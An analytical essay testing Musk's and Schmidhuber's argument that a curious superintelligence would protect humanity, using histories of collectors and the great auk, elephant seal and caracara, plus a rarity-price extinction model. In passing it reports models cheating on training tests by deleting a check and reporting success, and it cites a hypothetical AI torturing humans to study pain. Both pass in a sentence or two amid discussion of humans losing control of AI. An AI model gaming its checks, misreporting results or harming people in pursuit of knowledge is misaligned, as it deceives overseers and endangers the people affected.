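# When scientific interest endangered rare species, when it saved them, and what this suggests about a curious AI

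## The argument that a curious AI would keep humans safe

Some people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become far more intelligent than humans think that curiosity would make it safe. They argue that an AI that wanted above all to understand the world would keep humans alive, because humans are among the most interesting things in it. The best-known proponent is Elon Musk, who launched the AI company xAI in 2023. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a similar argument some years earlier.

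Nobody can yet observe how a curious superintelligence treats people. But we can test the idea that curiosity protects what it studies against the long record of human scientific interest in other species. Naturalists, museums and zoos have prized rare animals for what they could learn from them, and the results range from extinction to rescue. Museums and private collectors bought skins and eggs of the great auk, a flightless seabird, while it was dying out in the nineteenth century. In the 1980s biologists caught every California condor left in the wild, which is why the species is alive today.

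### Musk's argument, step by step

Musk gave a short version of this argument in July 2023, in a talk about his new company, xAI. He said that xAI's purpose was to understand the universe, and that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". Musk's reason, reported in *Fortune* by Shin (2023) in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, was that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together were probably less interesting than people.

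Musk gave the long form of the argument in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe, interviewed him for Collison's show Cheeky Pint. The argument starts from humans losing control of AI. Musk expects AI to exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years, and the human share of total intelligence to fall below 1% at some point after that. If there is a million times more machine intelligence than biological intelligence, he said, it would be foolish to assume that people could stay in charge. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* more bluntly that it would be "an exercise in vanity" for him to think that he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself, according to the transcript on Cockatoo.

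If orders will not work, only values are left, and Musk wants to build an AI that values truth, because a deluded mind will merely think it understands the universe. He also believes that false beliefs fail when tested against reality, as when an engineer gets the physics wrong and the rocket explodes. He thinks it is dangerous to train an AI to assert things it does not believe, or to hold beliefs that contradict each other. His example is HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith but keep them from knowing what it was, and so decided to kill them and deliver their bodies.

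Musk then argues that a mind must exist and be curious to understand the universe, so a mind with that goal will want intelligence to increase, diversify and last longer. He calls humanity's survival a corollary, because anyone trying to understand the universe will want to know, among other things, where humanity goes next. He says he loves Mars but finds it rather dull compared with Earth because it is "a bunch of rocks".

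The last step is to compare what the AI would gain and lose if it removed humanity and used the material for something else. It would gain a very small number of extra robots or solar cells. It would lose what Musk calls "the information associated with humanity", along with any chance to see how humans would have developed. A curious AI would value what it lost more than what it gained.

Musk told Patel that these claims "are only probabilities, they're not certainties", and he allowed that an AI might not stick to its mission. He has since repeated the argument with little change. The writer Walter Isaacson interviewed him on 6 August 2026 and broadcast the interview on 20 October, according to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). A fuller Chinese report, 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, reports him saying that a curious AI would be willing to support humans to see what they become, and that a future in which people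 live on several planets is far more interesting than a universe without people.

This argument depends on two claims. The first is that engineers can build an AI that really seeks the truth and keeps seeking it as it grows more capable. Patel was sceptical of this, pointing out that developers already catch models cheating on the tests they train on, for instance by deleting a check and reporting success. The second is that a really curious mind would protect what it found interesting. The history of zoology is relevant only to this second claim.

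Patel also raised the doubt that physicists in the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany discovered true things about nature, yet nobody would want those scientists to become more and more powerful because of it. Musk replied that people trapped in a system do their physics inside it, and mentioned the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who Musk said only wanted to go to the Moon. Patel answered that von Braun had still helped the regime. The same doubt applies to the study of animals, since a museum zoologist could describe a bird's anatomy scrupulously without caring much whether any of the birds were left.

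### More interesting than what?

Patel objected mainly to the word "interesting", asking, "Are humans really the most interesting collection of atoms?" Musk said they were more interesting than rocks. Patel replied that humans were surely less interesting than whatever a superintelligence could turn them into. When Musk granted that robots would do most of the colonising of the galaxy, Patel asked why an AI would not find the robots more interesting than the people.

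Musk answered that understanding needs both scale, by which he means the amount of intelligence, and scope, the number of different kinds of intelligence. A few more copies of the same robot would add very little scale and no scope, whereas removing humans would eliminate a whole kind of mind.

This reply is stronger than it may sound. Patel had asked what the best use of human matter would be, and Musk in effect answered that there is so little of it that the question hardly arises. An AI with a galaxy's resources would give up very little by leaving humans alone. Even if it could make something more interesting, it would have reason to keep them as long as they were worth more to it than the handful of machines it would get by clearing them away.

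But the reply depends heavily on Musk's choice of comparisons. He compares humans with rocks and with identical robots, which are about the least interesting alternatives he could have picked. Patel went on to imagine an AI that makes a million different varieties of robot. Scope would then no longer depend on humans, who would be one kind among a great many. They might still be worth keeping, but the loss of any one kind would matter less.

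The reply also leaves open how many people a curious AI would keep, and in what state. Patel pictured humans staying on Earth while the robots get their own star systems. He summed this up as "It just keeps us around because we're interesting", and Musk said he was only trying to be realistic. But an AI that wanted the information associated with humanity might need only a small population, or very good records. The blogger Scott Alexander and the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have made similar objections to Musk's plan.

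### The chimpanzees

Patel brought up chimpanzees, saying that humans are trying to understand the universe but are not expanding chimpanzees' territory. Musk answered that people have in fact set up protected zones for them: "Even though humans could exterminate all chimpanzees, we've chosen not to do so."

Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for. Musk replied that Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would make a point of telling it so: "Hey, Grok, that's your daddy." If curiosity were enough to make an AI want humanity to grow, Musk would not need to appeal to family feeling as well, even as a joke.

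Musk is right that people have not exterminated chimpanzees, but his comparison leaves out much of the history. The species is endangered, and scientific interest also led laboratories to infect captive chimpanzees with human diseases for decades to study those diseases. It is also not clear that curiosity created the reserves. People who campaign for chimpanzees are often fond of them or think that killing them is wrong, and governments like the income from tourists. Musk does not try to separate curiosity from these other motives, as he would have to do to credit it with the chimpanzees' survival.

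Musk has kept using chimpanzees as an example, but to make different points. 赵's *马斯克最新访谈* reports that he told *The Economist* humans will probably have lost control within ten years, because it is hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge of people. He told Isaacson that a superintelligence would most likely not care about humans, just as people let chimpanzees live in the jungle without managing their affairs. On a *Tablet* magazine podcast in December 2026, he used chimpanzees to explain why aliens have never made contact. 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落* (2026) reports his guess that aliens may find human civilisation too primitive to bother with, like travellers who see an island of chimpanzees from their boat and sail on because there is nothing to talk about.

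That last picture fits poorly with the rest of the argument. The aliens in it presumably understand the universe well, since they have travelled far through it, yet they give humanity only a glance. Musk may be right about them, but then humans are safe because they are ignored rather than because they are interesting, and that safety lasts only until somebody wants the island. In the *Tablet* interview he also gave a reason for keeping humans that doesn't depend on curiosity. He described them as a backup, because they have shown that they can keep going on Earth and digital superintelligence has yet to show that it is reliable. He put the chance of an AI killing everyone, or nearly everyone, at more than zero.

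Musk also relies on interest to keep people alive when he discusses the idea that the universe is a computer simulation, which he takes seriously. In the transcript that Patel published in *Elon Musk*, Musk reasons that whoever runs the simulations will terminate the boring ones, so humanity should stay interesting. On that theory, interest protects humanity only until the observer gets bored.

### Schmidhuber's version

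Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks best known for a technique called long short-term memory, has spent much of his career trying to build curious machines. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* he described programs that invent and solve their own problems to improve their knowledge of how the world works. He also doubted that anyone could ensure that only provably friendly AIs would exist, so, like Musk, he starts without much faith that people can control AI.

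His hopeful claim has a strong and a weak form. The strong form appears in the title of *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, an interview by Koshy (2017) for the Indian newspaper *The Hindu*. According to the programme notes for a later interview, on VoiceRank, he expects machines that do science to be fascinated by their own origins and "motivated to protect life". A scientific AI would want to study humans and the rest of the biosphere because it came from them, much as people dig for the bones of early hominids.

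The weak form of the argument is in his own essay, Scientific American's *Falling Walls*. There he expects most AIs to turn to space, which has far more to offer them, since the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He expects only some to remain fascinated with life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". That condition matters because curiosity about a thing tends to fall as knowledge of it rises. A superintelligence would presumably learn fast, so if it protected humans in order to understand them, it would have less reason to do so each year.

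Elsewhere his argument hardly depends on AIs being fascinated by humans. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that most beings are mainly interested in those similar to themselves. Frogs are interested in other frogs, and superintelligent AIs will be interested in other superintelligent AIs. He told BCG that humans have little to fear from this, because people do not kill ants just for being less clever, and he reckons that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans. This argument from indifference is reasonable for ants, which live nearly everywhere in such numbers that a builder can pour concrete over a nest without threatening the species. An animal confined to one island does not have that margin of safety, and in this comparison neither do humans, who are confined to one planet.

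### The opposite reading of history

In July 2023, the month of Musk's talk, David Ansell pointed out in a letter to the *Guardian* that curious people have also stuck pins through insects and put other human beings on display. Musk associates human curiosity with protecting animals, as in a nature reserve, while Ansell associates it with collecting dead ones for study or show.

Musk and Ansell both argue from examples, and each has picked the ones that suit him. Musk's argument is mostly about whether humanity would survive, while Ansell's examples are about what happens to the individual being studied. A species can fare differently from its members. An entomologist who pins a common beetle kills it without noticeably affecting its species, and a reserve may save a species while still leaving many of its members to die of hunger or disease. People hoping to live alongside a superintelligence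 would want both humanity and individual people to be safe.

Past cases can refute general rules about curiosity. Musk says that an AI with understanding as its mission would want to watch what becomes of humanity, which is a general claim about what curiosity leads to. One well-documented case in which naturalists valued a species and helped drive it extinct is enough to show that curiosity does not always lead people to preserve what interests them. The opposite rule, that curiosity always destroys, can also be refuted by a single clear rescue. Cases can also show *how* interest leads to harm or help, for example by making skins worth money or by paying for years of fieldwork, and one can then ask whether the same thing could happen with an AI.

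The historical cases cannot show how likely a curious AI would be to keep humans safe. Historians write about the dramatic episodes, not the many thousands of species that scientists described, put in a drawer and never affected, so counting harms and rescues among famous cases gives no rate that anyone should apply to AI. Besides curiosity, human scientists were influenced by salaries, rivals, consciences and laws. An AI might have none of these, or might have other restraints that no Victorian collector had. Humans might also be able to negotiate with an AI, which no rare species could do with the scientists who studied it.

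*Scientific interest* here means the wish to describe, explain, collect or study a thing, as distinct from affection for it or concern for its welfare, though the same person often has both. An *epistemically motivated AI* is one whose final goal is knowledge or understanding for its own sake. A system that studies proteins in order to design a drug does not qualify. *Godseed* (2014), a paper on what superintelligent AIs with various goals might do, includes a pure case, an AI that "only wants to understand". In the paper's example, this AI tortures humans to measure how much pain they can tolerate, which the definition does not rule out. Musk's Grok would be a mixed case, because it also has instructions to remember its father.

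Three questions then apply to every species in the record.

Some scientists wanted a skin for a collection that lacked one. Others wanted to know how the living animal fed or bred, which they could not learn from a skin. Some had come to care about the animal as well as being curious about it. A rescue by scientists who cared about the animal is weaker evidence for Musk's argument than it looks, because he argues that curiosity itself would lead an AI to keep humans safe.

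Collectors can harm a rare species by killing animals themselves, paying others to kill them, or publishing where the last ones live. Shooting ten birds has little effect on a population of a million but nearly wipes out a population of twelve. Scientists have also helped species by breeding animals in captivity and finding out why a population was failing.

*What would have happened without them?* This is usually the hardest of the three questions to settle. By the time a species is rare enough to interest museums, hunters, settlers or introduced cats have normally done most of the killing. A naturalist who took some of the last survivors may have made no difference if sealers would have killed them the next season anyway. A zoo that bred the last known animals may deserve less credit than it claims if a wild population survived elsewhere. The evidence is often a ship's log, a dealer's letter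 or a later survey that found animals nobody expected, and in some cases it supports no more than a guess.

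## The great auk and the price of rarity

Sailors had been killing great auks for three hundred years by the time museums began to compete for them, so it is hard to say what scientific interest did to the species. Collectors paid for the last hunts in Iceland, but other people had already wiped out most of a population of perhaps millions. As far as anyone in Iceland knew, only a few dozen pairs were left by then, all on one rock.

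### Three centuries of hunting

The great auk lived on both sides of the North Atlantic and came ashore only to breed, on remote rocky islands. It swam well but could not fly, so a person who landed on its island could run it down. Each pair laid one egg a year and did not lay another if they lost it.

People had eaten great auks since prehistory. The killing grew much heavier after 1497, when Europeans discovered the fishing grounds off Newfoundland and began to send 300 to 400 ships there every year. Crews set up fishing stations near the colonies and took birds from them. Two vessels once killed about a thousand auks in half an hour off Funk Island, the main breeding site in the Americas, as Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues report in *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk* (2019). One sailor found "more meat in one of these than in a goose",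 according to the London Review of Books' review of *The Last of Its Kind*, a 2024 book by the Icelandic anthropologist Gísli Pálsson. In the late eighteenth century, merchants also began to buy the feathers, and hunters lived on Funk Island all summer to supply them.

By the early nineteenth century the last few breeding birds were on rocky islets off the south-west of Iceland. The best of these was the Geirfuglasker, the Great Auk Skerry, which had plenty of room for nests. The sea around it was dangerous, and Icelanders believed that elves lived there. One old man swore that it had "never, never, never" crossed his mind to row out to it. Pálsson wonders whether fear of the elves protected the auks, and the reviewer of his book in The New York Review of Books thinks this highly likely. The reviewer compares the skerry with a place in Papua New Guinea where about a hundred tree kangaroos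 survived while people thought evil spirits haunted it. Within a year of the village priest driving the spirits out, hunters had killed nearly all the kangaroos.

In 1830 volcanic activity sank the Geirfuglasker. The only suitable nesting site left was on Eldey, a steep stack nearby with a single low shelf of rock. Icelanders had never rowed there, because they thought a boat couldn't land, but the next spring a bird hunter and his crew landed and found dozens of breeding pairs. They took sixteen auks on two trips in 1832 and twenty-four more in 1833.

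### The market for skins and eggs

By then a great auk was worth more as a specimen than as food. *An ‛Aukward’ Tale* (Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues, 2017) recounts that hunters made several trips to Eldey between 1830 and 1841, killed auks there and sold them for exhibition. Pálsson found no secrecy or shame about these hunts in the Icelanders' own accounts. The Icelanders relied on seabirds for food, and the great auk differed from the others only in that foreigners would pay a lot for its skin and eggs.

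After three years with no recorded catch, a merchant named Carl Siemsen commissioned a trip to Eldey to look for any remaining auks. Historians know what happened because two English naturalists, John Wolley and Alfred Newton, went to Iceland in 1858 and interviewed as many of the crew as they could find. Fourteen men had set out one evening around the beginning of June 1844, expecting to row for twelve hours. Only three dared to jump ashore. They saw two great auks among the smaller seabirds and ran after them. *When dates disagree* (Snyderman, Burgio and colleagues, 2026) quotes one man's account: "I took him by the neck and he flapped his wings." He strangled the bird, and his companion caught the other. The third man, Ketill Ketilsson, gave up the chase at a cliff when "his head failed him". He found the pair's egg, saw that it had cracked, and put it back.

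Siemsen never got his birds, because the leader of the expedition, Vilhjálmur Hákonarson, sold them to another man. That man sold them to an apothecary in Reykjavik, who skinned them and sent the skins and organs to Denmark. The organs are still in Copenhagen, but scholars lost track of the skins. In 2017 Thomas and colleagues compared DNA from the organs with DNA from five skins that experts had suspected were the missing ones, and found that the male's was in Brussels. The director of the museum there had bought it in 1847, after it had passed through several dealers. The researchers guessed that the female's skin might be in Cincinnati, because a London firm had mixed up four great auks while selling a dead collector's estate. The guess was right, as Cincinnati Museum Center announced in *Cincinnati specimen helps solve 180-year-old extinction mystery* (2025).

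The two skins could go missing because nobody at the time recognised them as the last. Buyers wanted a great auk because they did not have one, and a skin was enough for them. About eighty mounted skins survive in collections, and in 1885 the ornithologist Symington Grieve traced 68 eggs. Yet the collectors learned so little about how the bird lived that biologists modelling its decline have to borrow figures from the razorbill, its closest living relative. Musk expects a curious AI to value humanity as a kind of mind it could not replace. Museums valued the great auk in much the same way, and they wanted a dead one because no other bird in their collections could stand in for it.

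Interest in keeping great auks alive in captivity might have helped the species. The birds were easy to tame. The Danish scholar Ole Worm walked one on a leash in the seventeenth century, and another lived at the court of Louis XIV. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books suggests that a captive flock might have outlived the wild birds, just as captive herds of Père David's deer outlived the wild ones. Newton hoped to bring a live auk to London Zoo, but he reached Iceland fourteen years too late.

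### What the food hunt could have done alone

In 2019, Thomas and colleagues investigated whether the great auk was already in trouble before the ships arrived, for instance because of a changing climate. They assembled the mitochondrial genomes (the small set of genes that animals inherit from their mothers) of 41 birds. The oldest bones were about 15,000 years old, and the most recent birds died in the nineteenth century. Genetic diversity stayed high to the end, and they found no sign of a decline before intensive hunting began around 1500. They admit that this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a fast decline in a long-lived bird leaves little trace in its DNA, but it does count against the idea that the species had been declining for thousands of years.

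They then simulated the hunt. Starting with 2 million birds, about half of them mature, they removed a fixed number every year and checked whether the species survived for 350 years. It always survived when hunters killed 180,000 birds a year, or 9% of the original population, and took about 26,000 eggs. When hunters took the same number of eggs but killed 210,000 birds, it died out in every run. When they killed 210,000 birds but took no eggs, it died out in 71% of the runs, or in 19% if the surviving birds lived longer as the colonies thinned out.

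These limits are almost certainly too high, because in the simulation every mature bird bred, every egg produced a chick, and the natural death rate was as low as that of any living member of the auk family. When Thomas and colleagues used the razorbill's death rate and somewhat more realistic breeding, the population could withstand the loss of only about 40,000 birds a year, and even then between a fifth and a third of the runs ended in extinction.

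Real hunters probably killed far more than that. If each of 400 ships had spent half an hour a year killing auks at the rate reported from Funk Island, they would have killed 200,000 birds a year. This extrapolates from a single incident, but half an hour a year is a modest assumption for hungry crews, and the estimate leaves out the feather hunters. Collectors took very few by comparison. At the Funk Island rate, the two vessels would have needed about two and a half minutes to kill as many great auks as now stand in all the world's museums.

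So the food and feather hunt could have wiped out the species without science. But the simulation doesn't describe the species' last years well, because its hunters aim for the same 210,000 birds every year, however few are left. Real crews could not have done that once a colony was down to a few dozen pairs, and nobody who wanted meat or feathers would have sent fourteen men on a twelve-hour row for two auks. The hunt explains how millions of birds became dozens, but the last trip needed a buyer who wanted the birds for some other reason.

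### Why hunting for profit usually stops

Economists have long thought that hunters who work for profit will rarely kill off a species, because the last animals cost too much to find. The standard model has two equations. Write x for the number of animals left and E for hunting effort, which might be the number of boats that go out:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K) − qxE

dE/dt = α(pqxE − cE)

The first equation gives the change in the population. Without hunting, the population grows at a rate r when animals are few, and growth slows to zero as the population nears K, the largest number the habitat can feed. This is called logistic growth. Hunters remove qxE animals, where q measures how easy the animals are to catch.

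The second equation gives the change in hunting. Hunters sell each animal for a price p and spend c on each unit of effort, so the bracket is their profit. More boats go out when hunting makes money, and fewer when it loses money. The number α sets how quickly hunters respond.

Dividing the total cost, cE, by the catch, qxE, gives the cost of catching a single animal, c/(qx). This cost doubles whenever the population halves. If the price stays fixed, then below some population an animal costs more to catch than it sells for. Hunting then declines and the species recovers.

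Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006), in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction*, changed one thing in this model by letting the price depend on x, so that it rises as the species gets rarer. If the price rises faster than the cost of hunting, hunting becomes profitable again once very few animals are left. Each kill then raises the price further, which attracts more hunters. They named this feedback the *anthropogenic Allee effect*. In an ordinary Allee effect, a small population shrinks further for natural reasons. Its members may fail to find mates or be too few to defend themselves. "Anthropogenic" means that people cause the decline.

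### An example with numbers

Suppose that finding and catching a bird costs 100/x pounds when x are left. Suppose also that buyers pay either a fixed 1 pound or 0.5 + 2000/x² pounds, which is close to 50 pence when the birds are common and rises steeply when they are rare.

| Birds left | Cost of catching one | Fixed price | Price that rises with rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | £0.50 | £1.00 | £0.55 |
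| 100 | £1.00 | £1.00 | £0.70 |
| 50 | £2.00 | £1.00 | £1.30 |
| 20 | £5.00 | £1.00 | £5.50 |
| 10 | £10.00 | £1.00 | £20.50 |

At the fixed price, hunting pays as long as there are more than 100 birds. Below 100, every catch loses money, so hunting stops and the birds recover.

With the rising price, hunting pays whenever 0.5 + 2000/x² is greater than 100/x. Multiplying both sides by x² and rearranging gives

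0.5x² − 100x + 2000 > 0

The left side is zero when x = 100 ± √6000, which is about 22.5 or 177.5. Hunting pays above about 177 birds, loses money between 177 and 23, and pays again below 23. A population of 60 will normally grow back towards 177, where hunting stops it from growing further. But if a storm, a disease or a volcanic eruption pushes it under 23, each bird is worth more than it costs to catch, and hunters go on until none are left.

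This picture is a little too simple. In *High prices for rare species can drive large populations extinct* (2017), Holden and McDonald-Madden solved the equations for a family of rising prices that includes this one. They found that no fixed number of birds divides safety from extinction, because the outcome also depends on how many hunters are already at work. A population of 20 may climb back past the danger line if hardly anyone is hunting it yet, while a population well above the line may fall through it to extinction without any accident, because a fleet that grew while the birds were plentiful does not disband as soon as hunting becomes unprofitable. The 50 pence that buyers always pay makes such a collapse more likely, since it keeps drawing boats out when the birds are still common.

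They also point out that their equations end in extinction only if the price rises without limit, because the cost of catching a bird does. In the example, if no buyer would pay more than 5 pounds, hunting would stop at 20 birds. But real birds could still be hunted to extinction at a finite price, because the cost becomes infinite only because the equations allow fractions of a bird. The last whole bird would cost 100 pounds to catch, so a single collector willing to pay slightly more could still make it worth catching.

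### Do prices really behave like this?

Courchamp and colleagues' best evidence on collectors comes from Papua New Guinea, where villagers catch butterflies and sell them to insect collectors. Big butterflies might cost more because of their size, so the researchers divided each price by the wingspan. Rarer species still cost more, with a rank correlation of 0.39, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. They found nearly the same relation between rarity and price for hunting trophies of 57 kinds of wild sheep, goats and their relatives. Official protection can also draw attention to a species' rarity. Of 89 smuggled species that had moved up to the strictest list of the treaty on wildlife trade, 23 were traded illegally most around the time of the move. Some reptiles became expensive as soon as zoologists described them.

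All this shows that rare things tend to be expensive. But the feedback only occurs if the price of a single species rises as that species declines, and rises faster than the cost of hunting it. The butterfly figures cannot show this because they compare different species. Courchamp and colleagues acknowledge that correlation does not prove causation, and that the only true test would be to follow the demand for a single species as it grew rarer.

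The closest thing to such a test is discouraging for the theory. In *Range contraction enables harvesting to extinction*, Burgess, Costello and colleagues (2017) gathered 96 estimates of how the prices of fish and other aquatic products respond to supply. Typically, the price rose by only about 0.2% when supply fell by 1%. In the worked example, the cost of catching a bird rises by 1% for every 1% fall in numbers, so a price that responded this weakly would never catch up with the cost. Even for bluefin tuna, which conservationists often say is endangered by its high price, the rise was about 0.2%. The largest rise was about 1%, for Californian abalone, a shellfish.

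The market for great auks probably did not work like the market for tuna. A diner who cannot afford tuna can eat some other fish, but a museum that lacked a great auk had no substitute for one. Burgess and colleagues show that a perfect substitute tends to prevent a species from being exploited to extinction for profit. Dishonest taxidermists tried to supply one by stitching fake auks together from guillemots, and museums still discover these fakes in their collections.

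Burgess and colleagues found that hunting can also stay profitable when the survivors of a declining species crowd together, because hunters need not search for them and the cost per animal hardly rises. This fits the great auk well. Everyone knew where the colonies were, so killing on Funk Island would have stayed cheap until the colony was nearly empty. Crowding helped hunters less on Eldey, where the cost of a trip was spread over so few birds. A crew brought back twenty-four auks in 1833 and two in 1844, so each bird took about twelve times as much rowing. A merchant still thought the trip worth paying for, which suggests that the price of a skin had risen a good deal. But Courchamp and colleagues give no series of great auk prices, and they call the bird only "a possible example" of their effect.

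### Would the great auk have survived without collectors?

In *A Human Taste for Rarity Spells Disaster for Endangered Species*, Gross (2006) writes that scientists and museum collectors probably killed off the last great auks. This seems right for Iceland, since Siemsen's commission was the reason for the 1844 trip and Icelanders had left Eldey alone until 1830. Without the market, fishermen might still have learned to land there for other seabirds and taken any auks they met, but they would have had much less reason to keep going back.

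The pair killed in 1844 may matter less than their fame implies, since two birds with a cracked egg were unlikely to save any species. The collectors' market probably did its worst damage in the 1830s, when dozens of pairs were still on the shelf and one crew took forty birds in two years.

In the western Atlantic, by contrast, the evidence suggests that collectors had little to do with the great auk's disappearance. Snyderman and colleagues compiled 143 historical sightings to estimate when the bird disappeared from each region. Only three of the western records come from specimens with a known collection date, compared with seventeen of the eastern ones, although collectors may have left fewer records in the west. The best estimate for the disappearance is 1851 in the eastern Atlantic and 1860 in the western, but the ranges of error overlap so much that the order is uncertain. The International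 Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the official list of threatened species, accepts a sighting off Newfoundland in 1852 as probably genuine, so the Eldey pair were probably not the last great auks alive.

The evidence suggests that hunters for food and feathers had doomed the great auk across most of its range, and that collectors then destroyed what may have been its last chance of survival, on Eldey. We can only guess whether a few dozen pairs on one ledge could have recovered.

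### Newton's change of course

Wolley and Newton were collectors themselves and had gone to Iceland hoping to bring back great auks. Bad weather kept them from reaching Eldey. They also hired an Icelander, Eiríkur Magnússon, to search a different Great Auk Skerry off the south-east coast, under a contract that Pálsson quotes at length. Magnússon was to take no more than half of the birds he found, up to eight, but if he found only one, he was to take it.

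Pálsson sees the contract as an attempt to balance collecting against protection. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thinks he may make too much of it, since at that point the two men knew only that the bird had become scarce. The reviewer also gives the argument for shooting an animal that really is the last of its kind. It cannot breed, and if the collector leaves it alone, it will die anyway and everything people could have learned from its body will be lost. Somebody who wants only knowledge would find this hard to answer, but it is a dangerous rule because a collector who finds one bird can seldom know there are no others.

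The interviews changed what Newton believed, because he and Wolley could find no reliable record of a great auk after 1844 and the hunters had told them exactly where the last ones went. Wolley died in November 1859, and Newton published a summary of their findings in 1861. He knew his fellow collectors would hunt any surviving birds, and wrote that if the species did survive in some unknown place, its extinction "must speedily follow on its rediscovery".

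Newton came to believe that people drove species extinct gradually, by "making them grow rare", at a time when most people found it hard to imagine that humans could wipe out a species. People could therefore also stop it, and he believed there was "yet time to save many otherwise expiring species". He lectured and wrote about protecting birds, and served on the committee that drafted the Sea Birds Preservation Act of 1869, which made it illegal to hunt seabirds in Britain between April and August.

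Curiosity helped bring this about, since Newton was trying to find a great auk when he learned how the species had died out. But the same facts could have helped a dealer who wanted to know how scarce his stock was. Newton used them to protect birds because the destruction of birds troubled him, and even so, he kept collecting. He eventually owned seven great auk eggs, and he spent forty years on a catalogue of the ten thousand eggs Wolley had left him. The act he helped draft protected the birds but let collectors keep taking their eggs, and taking eggs from wild birds' nests did not become illegal until 1954.

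## The elephant seal and the caracara of Guadalupe Island

Newton predicted that if anyone rediscovered the great auk, collectors would soon finish it off. Something similar nearly happened to the northern elephant seal. Many naturalists thought it was extinct when, in 1892, two collectors found a handful on Guadalupe, a remote Mexican island in the Pacific, and shot nearly all of them. The species survived and now numbers about 200,000. In 1900 another collector on the island saw eleven Guadalupe caracaras, large scavenging falcons that lived nowhere else, and shot nine of them. He thought they were common, but he may have killed the last flock.

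### Hunting for oil

An adult male elephant seal is about sixteen feet long, with a drooping snout and a thick layer of blubber, which whalers boiled down for oil. The northern species once came ashore along nearly a thousand miles of coast, from just north of San Francisco to southern Baja California. By the late 1850s whaling crews had killed all but a few scattered groups.

In *An Account of Recent Captures of the California Sea-Elephant* (1885), Charles Townsend, a naturalist who later ran the New York Aquarium, reported what old sealers had told him. They said that by about 1860 the seals were so scarce that hunting them no longer paid, and that from 1865 until nearly 1880 they saw only stragglers. This fits the standard economic model of hunting, which also predicts that hunters will return once numbers recover. In 1880 a crew found a herd at San Cristobal Bay, on an uninhabited part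 of the Baja California coast, and by the end of 1884 sealers had killed about 400 seals there and on Guadalupe. One crew spared a few females and young in March 1884, but another crew killed them in May.

Townsend arrived that October to get specimens for the Smithsonian Institution. He found three young seals asleep on the beach at San Cristobal Bay, and his captain advised leaving them there to attract bigger ones. The crew killed one seal in November and fifteen more on 31 December. Townsend saw no sign of seals on that beach when he returned in 1911, so the sixteen killed for the Smithsonian may well have been the last of a colony that the oil trade had almost destroyed.

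### Seven out of eight

Townsend wrote in 1885 that the sealers had made "a pretty clean sweep", citing his own careful search of the coast and islands. In *The Northern Elephant Seal* (1912), he admitted that bad weather had made him miss a beach on the north-west side of Guadalupe. A sealing captain told him that eighty elephant seals had been on that beach in 1883.

He finally saw this beach in May 1892. The State Department had sent him to identify the fur seals of Guadalupe for an international arbitration over sealing, and A. W. Anthony, a field collector, went with him. Under the cliffs they found eight elephant seals, or nine according to Anthony, and killed seven. Bad weather then forced them to abandon four of the carcasses, so those seals were of no use to any museum.

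Both men thought the species was about to die out. Golden (1991) quotes Townsend's description of the seals as among "the last of an exceedingly rare species". In *Expedition to Guadalupe Island, Mexico, in 1922*, Anthony (1925) gave their reason for shooting. He recalled that naturalists regretted killing survivors but thought it justified, because museums needed specimens and whalers or sealers would kill the animals anyway. This argument for salvage collecting depended on that prediction.

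The forecast was wrong for the next two decades. Townsend listed every elephant seal he knew people had taken in Baja California between 1880 and 1911. The list is probably incomplete, but it shows no catch by oil hunters after 1884. It includes 35 seals that collectors took from Guadalupe from 1892 onwards. An agent of Walter Rothschild, a British banker with a private museum, took fourteen of these in 1907 from a herd of about forty. Townsend thought the species would probably have died out if oil hunters had visited the island. A few dozen animals were hardly worth an oil crew's voyage, but museums would send people a long way for them. As far as the record shows, collectors who expected somebody else to kill the seals were the main human threat to them in those years.

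### Where the other seals were

In 1911 Townsend found about 125 seals on the beach where the 1892 shooting took place. The species would have died out if only one seal had survived the shooting, so there must have been others that he and Anthony had not seen.

They were almost certainly at sea. Elephant seals come ashore to breed in winter and again to moult in spring or summer, and between these visits they swim as far as the Gulf of Alaska to feed. Males and females moult at different times. Carretta, Baker and colleagues (2025) explain in *U.S. Pacific Marine Mammal Stock Assessments* that even now nobody can count the whole population directly, because the age groups are never all on land at once.

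The men who hunted the seals did not know this. Old sealers told Townsend they had never seen an elephant seal beyond the surf. If they had been right, anyone who searched all the beaches would have seen nearly every seal alive. Their mistake also helps explain how a species reported extinct could produce a herd of several hundred by the early 1880s.

Estimates of how many elephant seals survived the 1890s range from about 10 to 100. Townsend put the herd at 150 in 1911. To reach that number from twenty in 1892, it would have had to grow roughly 11% a year. US government biologists use 12% a year as their default maximum growth rate for seals, so twenty is possible but probably a little low, especially since collectors took another eighteen seals between the two visits. If about twenty were left after the shooting in 1892, the seven seals killed had been roughly a quarter of the species.

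### Nine out of eleven

The caracara's decline began with goats, which whalers had left on Guadalupe to provide fresh meat. By 1887 hunters were exporting 15,000 goat skins a year. Goat herders poisoned and shot the caracaras because they believed the birds killed young goats. Anthony blamed introduced cats for destroying the island's land birds, but a bird as large as the caracara would have been difficult prey for a cat.

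Collectors took many of the rest. In 1933 Clinton Abbott of the San Diego Society of Natural History tried to trace every specimen. His *Closing History of the Guadalupe Caracara* lists 37, not counting a series that burned in San Francisco in 1906. Edward Palmer, who collected for the Smithsonian, took 24 of them in 1875. A friend of Palmer's recalled half a century later that Palmer had known the bird was dying out.

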